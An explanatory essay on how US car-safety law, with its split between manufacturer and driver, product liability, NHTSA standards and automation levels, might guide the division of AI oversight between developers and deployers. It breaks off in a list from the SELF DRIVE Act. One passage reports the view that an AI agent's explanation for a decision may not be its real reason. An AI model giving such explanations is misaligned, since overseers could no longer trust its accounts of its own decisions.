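# Dividing AI oversight between developers and deployers: what vehicle and driving law shows

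## The division between making and using, in cars and in AI

Road safety law in the United States treats the car and its driver separately. Suppose a driver runs into the back of a car stopped at a red light, crumpling the bumper and hurting nobody. Of the 6.1 million crashes that American police reported in 2023, 72% damaged only property, like this one, according to *Traffic Safety Facts 2023* from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety.

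Police officers and insurers will mostly have questions about the driver:

- Was the driver speeding, following too closely or looking at a phone?
- Was the driver sober, and did the driver hold a valid licence?
- Which insurance policy pays for the bumper?

The manufacturer comes into it only if something about the car looks wrong, and then the questions are different:

- Did the brakes meet federal standards when the company sold the car?
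- Did a defect in the design, the assembly or the warnings lengthen the stop?
- Do other cars of the same model have the same fault, so that the company must recall them, which means notifying the owners and providing a remedy?

The design/operation split is the use of one body of law for making a machine and another for using it. In American road law, it also follows the division between federal and state government. NHTSA's *AV Policy Section II*, a 2016 fact sheet on automated vehicles, gives the federal government responsibility for setting and enforcing safety standards for new vehicles and for recalls, a role that dates to a 1966 statute. The states license drivers, register vehicles, write and enforce traffic law, and regulate insurance and liability.

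### Five instruments of oversight

Governments and courts have five main tools for keeping driving reasonably safe, and each has one version for manufacturers and another for drivers.

| Instrument | For the manufacturer | For the driver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule-writing | Federal safety standards for new vehicles | State traffic laws |
| Permission to operate | Self-certification: the manufacturer declares that the car meets the standards, with no prior government approval | A driving test and a state licence |
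| Compensation | Product liability | Negligence, with an insurer usually paying |
| Punishment | Civil penalties, for example for delaying a recall | Traffic tickets and, in bad cases, prosecution |
| Correction after an incident | Recall | Suspension of the licence, or retraining |

A recall has a wider reach than a licence suspension because it covers every car with the same fault, while a suspension takes one bad driver off the road.

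Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, as when a driver looking at a phone hits someone. Strict liability is liability for harm whether or not anyone took reasonable care. Product liability is the liability of a maker or seller for harm caused by a defective product, and in American law part of it is strict. In a 1944 California case about an exploding soda bottle, Justice Roger Traynor gave a well-known reason for making it strict, which is that the manufacturer can insure against the injury and spread the cost over the public. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of how mock jurors assign fault when AI causes harm, extends that reasoning to most companies that train or deploy AI.

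Vicarious liability is liability for another person's wrong because of a relationship with them, such as employment. If the driver in the crash was delivering parcels for an employer, the employer may have to pay even if it did nothing careless.

### Where a person stops being the driver

SAE International, an engineering association, publishes the scale, from Level 0 to Level 5, that most of the industry uses to describe automated driving. According to PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout for the public that reproduces SAE's chart, the person in the driver's seat is driving at Levels 0 to 2 but not at Levels 3 to 5.

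At Level 0 the car only gives warnings or intervenes briefly, as automatic emergency braking does. At Level 1 it either steers or controls its speed for longer stretches, and at Level 2 it does both at once. At all three levels the person must watch the road and correct the car when necessary, so Levels 1 and 2 are usually called driver assistance. A Level 3 system does the whole driving task in limited conditions. The person may look away from the road but must drive again when the system signals them to. A Level 4 system doesn't need a person to take over within its own limits, and the handout's example is a local driverless taxi. A Level 5 system does the same on every road and in all conditions. SAE calls a system at Levels 3 to 5 an automated driving system.

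The scale mainly tracks who has the job of watching, rather than how good the technology is. Mercedes-Benz has sold cars with both Level 2 and Level 3 systems, and its more versatile system has the lower number. MB.Drive Assist Pro can take a car from its starting point to its destination through city streets. It is still Level 2 because the person must supervise with hands on the wheel, DeMattia reports in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*. The company's Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, worked only on certain stretches of highway in Nevada and California, by day, in good weather and at up to 40 mph. It was the only Level 3 system for private cars in the country when Mercedes paused it in January 2026, according to Dnistran in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. General Motors plans an eyes-off system, starting with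 the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ, Walford (2026) reports in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*.

Level 3 is awkward because NHTSA still calls the person in the car a "driver" when, on SAE's chart, that person is not driving. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation* describes the system as handling all aspects of driving "while driver remains available to take over". The levels also describe features rather than whole vehicles, as Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* points out, so the same car can have a human driver on a side street and none in a highway traffic jam ten minutes later.

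The scale also doesn't settle who the driver is in law. An early summary from SAE, *Automated Driving*, describes the levels as "descriptive rather than normative and technical rather than legal". State legislatures had to decide the legal question themselves. Amanda Essex and Ben Husch, who worked for the states' legislative association, surveyed the resulting laws in 2017 in Mobility Engineering's *Automated Driving*. Most of the states that had decided the point gave the legal role of "operator" to the person who switches the system on, whether or not that person is in the car. An engineer could therefore describe a trip as having no human driver even though, under state law, it had a human operator, possibly miles away.

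From here on, "operator" means whoever or whatever carries out the task moment by moment. That is a person on a Level 2 trip and the automated driving system on a Level 4 trip, regardless of what the statute says.

### The AI supply chain

Carmakers buy parts from hundreds of suppliers, but one company certifies the finished car that the driver receives. AI systems tend to pass through more companies on the way to the user, and those companies often change what the system does. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain that runs from a developer through one or more deployers to a user, and ends with a person who experiences the result but had no part in producing it.

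An imaginary online shop uses AI to process its refunds. The developer is the organisation that trains the AI model or builds the AI system. The model is the trained program, and the system is the model together with the interface, filters and tools that make it usable. A software firm adapts the developer's model for refund work and offers it as a service, which the shop uses to process its claims. The firm and the shop are both deployers, meaning organisations that use an AI system in their own activity or service. The user is the employee who enters the day's claims into the system, and the person affected is the customer waiting for a refund.

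The roles overlap, because the software firm has built something as well as deployed it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls such a company a "downstream AI developer". Terms also vary between sources. Reed and colleagues call the firm in the middle the "deployer" and would call the shop a user, whereas under the EU's AI Act the shop is the deployer and the developer is a "provider".

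The number of parties matters because what one party knows does not reliably reach the others. As Reed and colleagues describe it, developers know the limits and common failures of their models but not how customers will use them. Deployers customise the model for the setting where harm occurs, but often have less technical skill than the developer. Users know best what they want from the system, but may never hear about weaknesses that developers or deployers have already found. Drivers don't know much about brake design either, but they can usually feel that the brakes are soft. The shop's employee has no comparable warning that a model handles some unusual type of claim badly.

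### Answering and acting

AI systems, like cars, vary in how much of the task they perform. If the refund system only reads each claim and recommends a decision, the employee still decides and sends the money. The employee is therefore still the operator, at least formally, though people who approve recommendations all day may stop reading them. But the employee might instead type "clear today's refund requests" and go to lunch, leaving the system to look up the orders, decide which claims are genuine, write to the customers and make the payments. That system is an AI agent, meaning an AI system that is given a goal, chooses its own steps and acts on outside systems.

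*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats a system with access to tools as an agent only if the system decides on the action. A system that calls a fixed function remains under control, while an agent exercises discretion by deciding whether, when and in what order to act. Reed and colleagues draw the same distinction. In their terms, the human user keeps "goal autonomy", the choice of what to achieve, and the agent has "solution autonomy", the choice of how to achieve it. The agent may also recruit other AI systems to help. The passenger in a driverless taxi, who chooses only the destination, is in much the same position as the employee at lunch.

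One response is to treat the agent as a member of staff. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* sees a policy advantage in making a company vicariously liable for an agent it deploys, as it would be for a person hired to do the same job. The company could not escape liability by pointing to the agent's "autonomy", just as it generally cannot by pointing to an employee's. Reed and colleagues doubt that the comparison is enough for regulators. They argue that agents are less predictable than employees because they don't reach decisions the way people do, and that an agent's explanation for a decision may not be the real one. Both positions could be right, because unpredictability is a good reason to doubt that a shop can supervise its agent as it supervises its staff, but a much weaker reason to leave the customer with the loss.

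Agents also depend on long supply chains. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, which documents 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025, found that most ran on models from a few companies, with other firms' software layered on top. It concluded that no single entity bears clear responsibility.

### Two divisions that are easy to confuse

"Who should regulate AI?" can be a question about which duties fall on the developer and which on the deployer, just as road law divides duties between the manufacturer and the driver. It can also be a question about which government should write and enforce those duties, such as the US federal government or the states, or the European Union or its members.

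Dividing duties between makers and users is different from dividing rule-writing between governments. The two divisions overlap in American road law, where the federal government mostly deals with manufacturers and the states mostly deal with drivers. The overlap is only partial, because product liability law, which targets manufacturers, is largely state law, and states may also inspect the cars themselves. In Europe, the AI Act sets separate duties for providers and deployers in a single Union law.

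Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law in the United States, concerns the division of authority between governments. A preemptive statute can move a subject from the states to the federal government without changing what anyone has to do, or it can remove a state duty without replacing it. The issue arose early in automated driving. Essex and Husch describe the SELF DRIVE Act, a bill passed by the House of Representatives in 2017, which would have barred states from regulating the "operator" of a highly automated vehicle. The states' traditional authority over drivers would then have covered only human drivers. A proposal to give AI development to the federal government and AI use to the states combines the division between governments with the division between developers and deployers, but an argument for one division does not automatically support the other.

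### When nobody else operates the machine

A split between design and operation assumes that someone other than the maker operates the machine. For most of the car's history, this was obvious. Fully automated driving breaks the assumption because, as Browne (2017) writes in *Self-Driving Cars*, computers replace human drivers and the manufacturer takes on the task of operating the vehicle.

If the car behind in the red-light crash were a driverless taxi, the questions for the manufacturer would still make sense. So would the questions about speed and following distance, but there would be no driver to answer them, no licence to suspend and no careless person to sue. All the instruments in the right-hand column of the table were written for a human driver, so they would have no one to apply to.

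With AI agents, the loss comes in degrees. The refund agent has a deployer and a user, but neither chose its steps. If a developer offers an agent directly to the public, the developer is also the deployer, and the only outsider is a user who supplied a goal. When a developer runs its own model internally, before or without releasing it, there is no outsider.

Part of the answer may be that responsibility moves to the maker. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026), a paper on copyright, patent and tort law, says that existing tort law looks at how far the user controls the output and how far the developer could foresee the harm. With a fully autonomous system, it argues, only what the manufacturer could foresee matters. Browne was relaxed about liability for a similar reason, expecting tort law to adapt and noting that Google, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo had already offered to take responsibility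 for crashes that their cars caused. Browne thought the harder problem was who should regulate. Reed and colleagues are less comfortable with making one party responsible for everything, because it would then answer for things outside its knowledge and control. Their objection is strongest where a deployer has reshaped the system, and has hardly any force where the developer runs the agent itself.

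A complete answer on liability would still fill only one row of the table. Traffic rules, licences, tickets and suspensions all applied to a human driver, and the duties now taking shape for AI deployers and users likewise depend on someone outside the developer being able to carry them out. What happens to those duties when the machine alone does the operating?

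## Who pays for a crash, the driver or the manufacturer

When a human driver rear-ends a car stopped at a red light, the car's owner has an easy claim against that driver, whose insurer pays for the repair. The sum is usually modest. Axios' *Insurers weigh who to blame when a self-driving car crashes* (2025) puts the average repair at a little over $4,700, almost double the 2009 figure. If software was driving, the repair costs the same, but the claim is much harder to bring.

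### The old division of the bill

*Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (Abraham and Rabin, 2018) describes the American system as "driver-focused". In most states a victim claims against a negligent driver, and the driver's compulsory liability insurance pays. Insurers base the premium on the owner, the relatives likely to drive the car and their accident records. About 12.6% of drivers break the law by carrying no insurance, and in some states the figure reaches 26%. Most states therefore require owners to buy, or insurers to offer, cover against being hit by an uninsured driver.

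Twelve states have no-fault schemes, in which injured people claim from their own insurer regardless of who caused the crash, and can sue the other driver only if their losses pass a threshold. These schemes are attractive because lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate people. Abraham and Rabin cite a RAND study from the 1980s in which legal fees took 45 cents of every dollar spent on car cases, and a later one that put the overhead of a true no-fault system at about 7 cents. However, no-fault schemes exclude property damage.

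The manufacturer comes in through product liability, which recognises three kinds of defect:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a badly fitted brake hose. The maker is liable even if it took every care.
- A design defect is a fault in the plan itself, so every car of the model has it. The victim usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented or reduced the harm.
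- A warning defect is a failure to give reasonable instructions or warnings about a risk.

The product liability categories still work fairly well for a Level 3 car. Abraham and Rabin point out that if the takeover alert fails to sound as designed, the victim has a simple manufacturing-defect claim. If the software never detected that the driver needed to take over, the claim concerns design or warnings, and the parties will have to argue about what it should have detected.

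The share of compensation that each side pays is harder to establish. Abraham and Rabin call manufacturers' product liability "a very secondary source" of compensation, but they rely on data about what causes crashes rather than who pays for them. The NHTSA survey they cite attributes about 90% of crashes to driver error and 2% to vehicle defects. Pankey (2023) cites criticism that another often-quoted NHTSA figure, that 94% of crashes involve human choice or error, is misleading. *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shavell, 2019) cautions that bad roads, weather and pedestrians caused some of the crashes blamed on drivers.

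Even a perfect count of what causes crashes wouldn't show how much money drivers and manufacturers each pay. *Automated Driving and Product Liability* (Walker Smith, 2017) notes that a manufacturer can owe money for a crash that a driver caused, and that victims and the public absorb some of the cost themselves. Drivers' insurers probably pay far more than manufacturers do, but it seems unsafe to estimate a ratio.

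### When a driver causes the crash and the car makes it worse

Manufacturers would pay an even smaller share of crash costs without the Eighth Circuit's decision in *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968). In February 1964, Erling Larsen was driving a borrowed Chevrolet Corvair in Michigan when it collided head-on with another vehicle, driving the steering mechanism back into his head. The solid steering shaft began 2.7 inches in front of the leading surface of the front tires and ran without a break to a point directly in front of the driver, so a frontal crash could push it straight back at him. Larsen claimed that the shaft had made his injuries worse, not that it had caused the collision.

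General Motors answered that it had no duty to design a car that was safe to crash in. It argued that colliding is not part of a car's intended use, even if the maker can foresee collisions. The trial court agreed and dismissed the case. Another federal appeals court had accepted the same argument two years earlier in *Evans v. General Motors*, a case about a frame that gave passengers no side protection.

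The Eighth Circuit thought this reading of "intended use" was unrealistic because some cars on busy roads will inevitably collide. The judges cited an estimate that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars are at some point involved in a crash that injures or kills someone. The court also had its own precedent, a case in which hard braking threw a passenger forward onto a jagged ashtray, blinding her in one eye. Ford had a duty to take care over the ashtray's design even though the ashtray hadn't caused the braking.

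The court limited the manufacturer's liability to the added injury. Suppose a driver hits a stopped car from behind and a seat collapses, leaving the occupant with $50,000 of injuries instead of the $10,000 they would have suffered in a sound seat. The manufacturer is liable for the extra $40,000, even though the driver caused the crash. General Motors objected that such amounts are hard to calculate. The judges replied that courts regularly divide damages, and that difficulty was no reason to leave the victim with nothing.

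The judges in *Larsen* sent the case back for trial without deciding whether the Corvair was defective. A later court, in *Polk v. Ford Motor Company*, called *Larsen* the landmark decision on liability for the "second collision", the one between the passenger and the inside of the car. This liability gave manufacturers a financial reason to prepare for other people's bad driving.

### Why two payers can be better than one

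The economic case for splitting liability starts from the idea that the threat of paying damages makes people prevent accidents. Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) developed this idea and argued for placing costs on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. In an early formal model by John Prather Brown (1973), injurers and victims each choose how careful to be. Shavell later added how much people do an activity, such as how many miles they drive. Much of the reasoning about injurers and victims also applies to drivers and manufacturers, because each controls a precaution that the other can't take.

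Suppose one car's crashes cause an expected loss of 300 dollars a year. Careful driving takes time and effort worth 40 dollars to the driver and reduces the expected loss by 120 dollars. A steering shaft that collapses on impact costs the maker 60 dollars and reduces the expected loss by 100 dollars.

| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Expected crash loss | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0 | 300 | 300 |
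| Careful driving only | 40 | 180 | 220 |
| Safer design only | 60 | 200 | 260 |
| Both | 100 | 80 | 180 |

Both precautions are worth having. If only the driver pays for crashes, the driver takes care, but liability gives the maker no reason to change the shaft, and the total is 220. If only the maker pays, it fits the better shaft, but the driver takes less care, and the total is 260.

Negligence and *Larsen* together can bring the total cost down to 180. A driver who stops being careful adds 120 to the expected loss and is liable for at least that much, so the driver does better to spend 40 on care. A maker that keeps the old shaft adds 100 and must pay for the added injuries, so it spends 60 to replace the shaft. Even when these incentives work perfectly, victims and their own insurers bear the remaining expected loss of 80, because nobody was at fault.

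The rule in *Evans* would have let the manufacturer ignore the 100. Unless buyers would pay extra for a safer shaft, the total would have stayed at 220.

Real drivers don't bear the whole charge, because they have insurance. Abraham and Rabin think liability gives drivers only very weak reasons to be safe, since victims almost never pursue a driver's own money and the main consequence is a higher premium later. In the example, the increase in the premium would have to exceed a third of the 120 to outweigh the 40. Drivers also have other reasons to be careful, including their own safety.

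### Software takes over the driving

When software drives the car, careful driving still costs 40 and saves 120, but the 40 is spent on things like testing and better sensors. Both precautions are now the maker's to take.

If only the owner is liable, the party that pays for crashes can take neither precaution. The owner can still drive fewer miles, maintain the car and install updates. The owner can also choose a different car, which is the only way the owner's liability influences the maker's engineers.

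Abraham and Rabin describe the several steps needed for insurance costs to change a car's design. Buyers would have to get insurance quotes for several models and let the difference affect what they bought. The manufacturer would then have to work out how much of a change in sales came from insurance costs, and redesign the car accordingly.

The example shows roughly how much buyers' attention to insurance costs matters. If buyers take full account of these costs, the maker will adopt both precautions, because buyers will pay 100 more for a car that saves them 220. If they notice only half of the saving, careful driving is worth 60 to them and costs 40, so the maker keeps it. The safer shaft is worth 50 to them and costs 60, so the maker drops it. If they notice less than a third, the maker drops both precautions and the total returns to 300. Liability would then give the maker no reason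 to take either precaution, though it might still do so to protect its reputation or satisfy a regulator.

Making the manufacturer pay for every crash would fix this, because the manufacturer would bear the whole 300 and choose both precautions. But under ordinary product liability, it pays only when someone proves a defect.

### Proving a software defect over a bumper

If a driverless taxi hits a car stopped at a red light, the taxi clearly should have stopped. If a human had been driving the taxi, the positions of the two cars would largely settle the claim, but a claim against the manufacturer for defective design requires much more evidence.

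Robert Rabin explained in Stanford Law School's *Fully Autonomous Vehicles Hit the Streets* that the victim has to show that a feasible alternative to the software existed and would have prevented or reduced the harm. Machine learning makes this harder, because the system keeps changing and the argument extends to updates the company might have made. Rabin doesn't think judges and juries are well equipped to decide such questions. In their article, he and Abraham add that the company may treat its algorithms as trade secrets.

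Recordings from the car may show, for example, that the taxi braked half a second late, which is better evidence than most human drivers provide. But they won't show whether a reasonable competitor's software would have braked in time.

If an expert charges $20,000 to investigate a crash, an owner who sues over a $4,700 repair and wins still loses more than $15,000, before legal fees. Abraham and Rabin expect few suits over property damage, mostly between insurers and manufacturers, because proving a defect costs too much for all but the largest losses. An insurer with hundreds of similar claims could spread the expert's bill across them. A company may also pay without being sued, as some carmakers have promised to, but such a promise doesn't necessarily give the owner a claim they can enforce.

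Whether victims can afford to bring small claims affects safety as well as fairness. If they could afford to pursue only a quarter of the losses in the example, the maker would face a charge of 30 for careless driving and 25 for the worse shaft, each less than the cost of prevention. The true share is probably higher when measured in dollars, since people sue over deaths and serious injuries, but makers could still pay almost nothing for frequent minor crashes.

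### Does the law need replacing?

Walker Smith thinks existing product liability is probably compatible with automated driving. Manufacturers would pay for "a bigger slice of a smaller pie" as crashes became rarer and a larger share of them involved the product. For example, if annual crash costs fell from 100 to 20 and the manufacturers' share rose from 2% to 75%, they would pay 15 instead of 2, while total costs would fall by 80.

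The increase could still slow adoption. Buyers may not weigh a higher sticker price against years of lower premiums, and manufacturers that can't predict their liability may delay sales or overcharge. Walker Smith suggests that this may be less of a problem for driverless taxis than for private cars, because the company can recover the cost gradually through fares. Marchant and Bazzi (2020) conclude in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* that manufacturers are right to fear what juries will do. But Johnson (2021), in *Overhyping Mass Torts for Autonomous Vehicles*, thinks the fear of mass litigation is no reason for Congress to displace ordinary injury claims.

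In 2017 Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, proposed keeping product liability but judging a driving program's design by the fleet's overall record rather than by a single crash. His reason was that the same program drives every car in the fleet. The maker would not be liable for the design if testing before sale showed that its cars were at least twice as safe as conventional ones and it warned buyers about the remaining risk, which it could do by disclosing the insurance premium. It would still be liable for malfunctions, such as a failed part or a programming error.

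Under this standard, a number would decide the case instead of a dispute between experts. That is an advantage in a small case, though the number will usually favour the manufacturer. Abraham and Rabin object that the standard is too easy. In some forecasts, automation prevents 80 to 90% of crashes, and liability would give a manufacturer that beats human drivers by that margin no reason to spend another 5 dollars to save 15. They compare this to a chainsaw guard, which can be defective even if the saw is twice as safe as one with no guard. Geistfeld would presumably reply that the standard is for a transitional period, and that a tougher one should follow once automated cars are normal.

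**Paying without proof of a defect.** Abraham and Rabin would drop the search for a defect. Their model is workers' compensation, in which employers pay for injuries at work regardless of fault and employees mostly give up the right to sue. Once a quarter of registered vehicles were at Level 4 or 5, a federal fund would pay for any bodily injury "arising out of the operation" of one. Manufacturers would finance it, at first according to market share and later according to their own cars' injury record. Each victim could receive:

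- unlimited medical expenses, apart from small deductibles and co-payments
- up to $1 million in lost wages
- up to $500,000 for specified permanent or long-term injuries

Heirs could receive up to $1 million for a death. In exchange, victims would lose nearly all their claims against the manufacturer, although they could still seek punitive damages for outrageous conduct where state law allowed it. Claims would go through the car owner's insurer, so claimants would not need to deal directly with a government office.

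In the worked example, the manufacturer would bear nearly the whole cost of injuries and therefore take both precautions. It is less clear who should qualify for payment. A pedestrian who steps directly in front of a car wouldn't, but a drunk driver who swerves into one is a harder case. Abraham and Rabin prefer to pay most people in ordinary cars who collide with an automated one, though they admit that the objection to paying negligent drivers is "powerful". They suggest excluding only egregious cases, which would bring back some of the arguments about fault that the fund was supposed to end. Under the 25% trigger, victims of the early cars would also have to rely on the law that Abraham and Rabin consider unsuitable for later ones.

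Kyle Logue, writing for the Cato Institute, would extend manufacturer liability to every car on the road, including those with human drivers. Judging by the figures in the table, this seems like a mistake because it removes the driver's reason to be careful, but it makes more sense if drivers hardly respond to liability anyway. Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* makes a similar argument, treating consumers as "systematically undeterrable" and supporting no-fault liability for physical harm from AI more widely.

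**Paying the state.** Shavell argues that making manufacturers pay the victims of every crash might not improve safety at all. Suppose two driverless cars collide and each owner loses $25,000, so the crash costs society $50,000. With no liability, each owner bears $25,000. If each must compensate the other, the payments cancel out and each still bears $25,000. The result is the same if the manufacturers pay, because they recover the money from their customers, ideally through a charge per mile. Each owner is compensated for a $25,000 loss but pays another $25,000 in charges.

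The model behind this is short. A traveller who goes *y* miles in a car with *x* dollars of safety built in receives

b(y) − x − k·y·Y·q·h

where b(y) is the benefit of the travel and Y is the mileage of other people. The term k·y·Y is the expected number of close encounters with other cars, q is the chance that an encounter becomes a crash, and h is the traveller's own loss. Society's calculation has 2h in place of h, because the other car is damaged too. Travellers therefore buy too little safety and travel too many miles, given what everyone else is doing.

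Shavell proposes that each owner, or each manufacturer, pay the state for the harm to the other car. The owner then bears the true cost of $50,000, half as direct loss and half as liability or mileage charges. Nobody has to prove a defect, and no court has to decide whether a car's sensors should have been able to detect black ice.

Shavell disagrees with Abraham and Rabin largely about what buyers know. In Shavell's model, buyers with no right to compensation understand the risks and demand safer cars, so the market already makes cars as safe as ordinary manufacturer liability would. Abraham and Rabin doubt that buyers will compare cars' safety. If they're right, manufacturer liability improves safety even when the victim gets the money. The effects also cancel out only if both parties are in cars. A crash with a pedestrian involves only one manufacturer, and Shavell accepts that ordinary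 strict liability may work tolerably well when one side suffers nearly all the harm.

Shavell argues that victims who receive nothing can buy their own insurance, which costs less to run than the courts. That is plausible for a damaged bumper but less reassuring for someone who can never work again, and Abraham and Rabin describe Americans as underinsured for long-term disability. The rule would also give both parties a reason to hide the crash, since together they would save $50,000. Shavell relies on electronic records and compulsory reporting to stop them. Taken literally, the rule would also require an injured pedestrian to pay the state for damage to the car.

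None of the three proposals would help the owner of the car at the red light very much. Geistfeld would rule out a design claim if the taxi's fleet had passed the safety test. Abraham and Rabin's fund covers only bodily injury, although most reported crashes damage only property, and they would prefer to abolish manufacturers' liability for property damage. Shavell would make the taxi company or the manufacturer pay the state, not the owner. In each case the owner would normally have to claim on their own collision insurance, if they had any. By contrast, under laws that make an insurer pay the victim first, any dispute with the manufacturer is settled after the victim has been paid.

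## Federal rules for vehicle design and state rules for driving

The rules that aim to prevent crashes follow the same division as the law on who pays for them. The federal government regulates the vehicle's equipment, and the states regulate how people drive. For example, a federal standard required the manufacturer of a school bus to fit a stop arm, the small stop sign that swings out from the side. When the bus stops to let children off, state traffic law requires the driver behind it to stop.

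If software is driving the car behind the bus, the state and federal governments both have a reasonable claim to write the rule about stopping. Stopping is part of driving, which states regulate, but whether this car stops depends on how a company designed it, and the federal government regulates vehicle design.

### The 1966 Act

The federal half of the division comes from the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, which required the federal government to issue safety standards for new vehicles. The Act defined a standard as a "minimum standard for motor vehicle performance" that is practicable, meets the need for safety and gives objective criteria.

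"Performance" here mostly means a result that the manufacturer may reach in its own way. In the main test of Standard 135, the brake standard for light vehicles, a car travelling at V km/h must stop within S metres, where

S = 0.10V + 0.0060V²

That gives 70 metres from 100 km/h and 20 metres from 50 km/h. The manufacturer can get there with discs, drums or something new.

Manufacturers certify their own cars, so NHTSA can only check afterwards, by buying a car and testing it. European authorities instead approve each type of car in advance.

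The Act bans companies from making for sale, selling, importing or introducing into interstate commerce a vehicle that fails a standard. It left the regulation of driving, including licences and insurance, to the states. But Congress passed a companion statute the same year, which offered states money for road safety programmes that followed federal guidelines.

Two clauses in the 1966 Act set the boundary between federal and state law. Under the preemption clause, once a federal standard is in force, a state may not keep a different standard for "the same aspect of performance". The saving clause preserves lawsuits by providing that complying with a federal standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law", the judge-made law behind most injury claims.

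### Airbags, seat belts and the Supreme Court

The two clauses are hard to reconcile. If a state jury finds a car defective because it had no airbag, the verdict affects the manufacturer much as a state standard requiring airbags would, and the preemption clause might forbid such a standard. But the saving clause protects the kind of lawsuit that led to the verdict.

The Supreme Court faced this problem in *Geier v. American Honda Motor Company* (2000). Alexis Geier had crashed a 1987 Honda Accord into a tree in Washington, D.C., and suffered serious injuries despite wearing a seat belt. She sued Honda for designing the car without an airbag. The federal standard then required airbags or other automatic restraints in only some of each manufacturer's 1987 cars, starting at 10%.

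Honda won by five votes to four. The majority accepted that the preemption clause did not cover lawsuits, because otherwise the saving clause would have almost no lawsuits to preserve. But it held that the saving clause does not protect a lawsuit that obstructs the purpose of a federal standard. The Department of Transportation had wanted manufacturers to introduce a mix of devices gradually, partly because it feared a public backlash against any single one. A duty to put an airbag in every 1987 Accord would have defeated that plan. Justice John Paul Stevens, in dissent, objected to displacing state law based on purposes the majority had inferred from the regulation's history and the agency's commentary.

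*Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America* (2011) looked similar, but the Supreme Court reached the opposite result. Thanh Williamson died in a head-on collision while riding in a 1993 Mazda minivan, in an aisle seat with only a lap belt. The federal standard let manufacturers choose between a lap belt and a lap-and-shoulder belt for that seat. The justices agreed unanimously that the family could sue. The regulator had left the choice open mainly because it thought shoulder belts in those seats weren't worth the cost, and it didn't particularly want to preserve a mix of belt types.

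A federal standard that leaves manufacturers a choice blocks a state lawsuit only if keeping that choice open was an important purpose of the standard. A court therefore has to work out why the agency wrote the rule as it did, sometimes decades later. Courts had to do this even in disputes about airbags and seat belts, which everyone agreed were matters of design.

### Standards that assume a human driver

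Many federal standards are based on the assumption that somebody is sitting behind a steering wheel. The brake test limits how hard the test driver may press the pedal. Other standards cover mirrors, defrosters and the display that shows which gear the car is in.

In 2015, Google was developing a car with no steering wheel or pedals and asked NHTSA how its standards applied. NHTSA's chief counsel replied in a February 2016 letter that the agency would treat Google's self-driving system, rather than any occupant, as the "driver". The chief counsel reasoned that if no person in the car could drive it, the driver was whatever was doing the driving.

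NHTSA's letter solved only some of Google's problems with the federal standards. If a standard required the driver to be able to see a display, Google could now argue that the software received the same information. But Standard 135 required a foot control for the brakes, and software can't operate a control by foot. For requirements like that, NHTSA told Google to seek an exemption or wait for the standard to be changed. The letter interpreted only federal vehicle standards, so it couldn't give the software a state driving licence or make it the defendant in a traffic case.

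NHTSA has since been rewriting the standards one at a time. It revised the crash-protection standards for cars without manual controls in 2022, and the law firm Covington (2026) describes a run of further proposals between March and June 2026. They would:

- exempt cars without manual controls from the rules on gear displays, windshield defrosting and windshield wiping
- let the tire information label go on the left side of a car that has no driver's side
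- remove the requirement for a hand or foot brake control in cars that no human will ever drive

Carter (2026) reports in *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes* that in October NHTSA proposed new equipment specifications for cars driven only by software.

A company that doesn't want to wait can ask for an exemption, which allows a limited number of non-compliant cars for a limited time. In the summer of 2026, Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, received one covering parts of eight standards. Tesla put its Cybercab on the road in Austin without an exemption, and by September NHTSA was investigating whether the car met the standards, according to Techdirt. This is possible because, under self-certification, the agency usually can't object until a car is in use.

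The brake proposal shows what the old standards leave out. Cars without pedals would still have to meet the same stopping distances, but Covington notes that NHTSA treats whether the brakes come on at the right moment as "an independent question" about the automated driving system. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes half a second late travels an extra 7 metres. Standard 135 covers the 20 metres after braking starts but not those 7 metres, which were previously the responsibility of the driver and the state.

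NHTSA now wants to regulate the 7 metres too. The Office of Management and Budget's agenda of planned federal rules includes one on repeatable tests of "behavioral competencies" for cars in which the system is the "sole driver". The agenda scheduled a preliminary notice for October 2026. The US Department of Transportation promised the "first safety standards for automated vehicle competency" in a strategy announced on 3 September (*Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*). NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Morrison wants standards objective enough for a manufacturer to know "with certainty" whether its car passes.

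That goal is demanding because it is much harder to say in advance what a competent driver does when a police officer waves traffic onto the wrong side of the road than to measure a stopping distance. Cities already see such problems. NACTO's *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026), a letter from an association of city transport officials, asked NHTSA for better guidance on interactions with emergency crews, who have been unable to move driverless cars quickly away from emergency scenes. The fix might be a better control for firefighters, which is plainly equipment, or a system that moves the car out of the way by itself, which looks more like driving.

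### The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026

Congress has considered doing something similar by statute. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, H.R. 7390, would write driving skills into federal vehicle law through a safety case, meaning a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe. A manufacturer could not sell an automated driving system, or a car equipped with one, unless it had developed a safety case. This would describe the system's sensors, backups and operating conditions, give the manufacturer's analysis of its safety, and explain how the car meets a list of competencies. Most of these would look at home in a driving test. The system must be able to:

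- recognise when it is leaving the conditions it can handle
- respond properly to pedestrians and cyclists
- detect and respond to emergency vehicles and school buses
- comply with any applicable state or local traffic law

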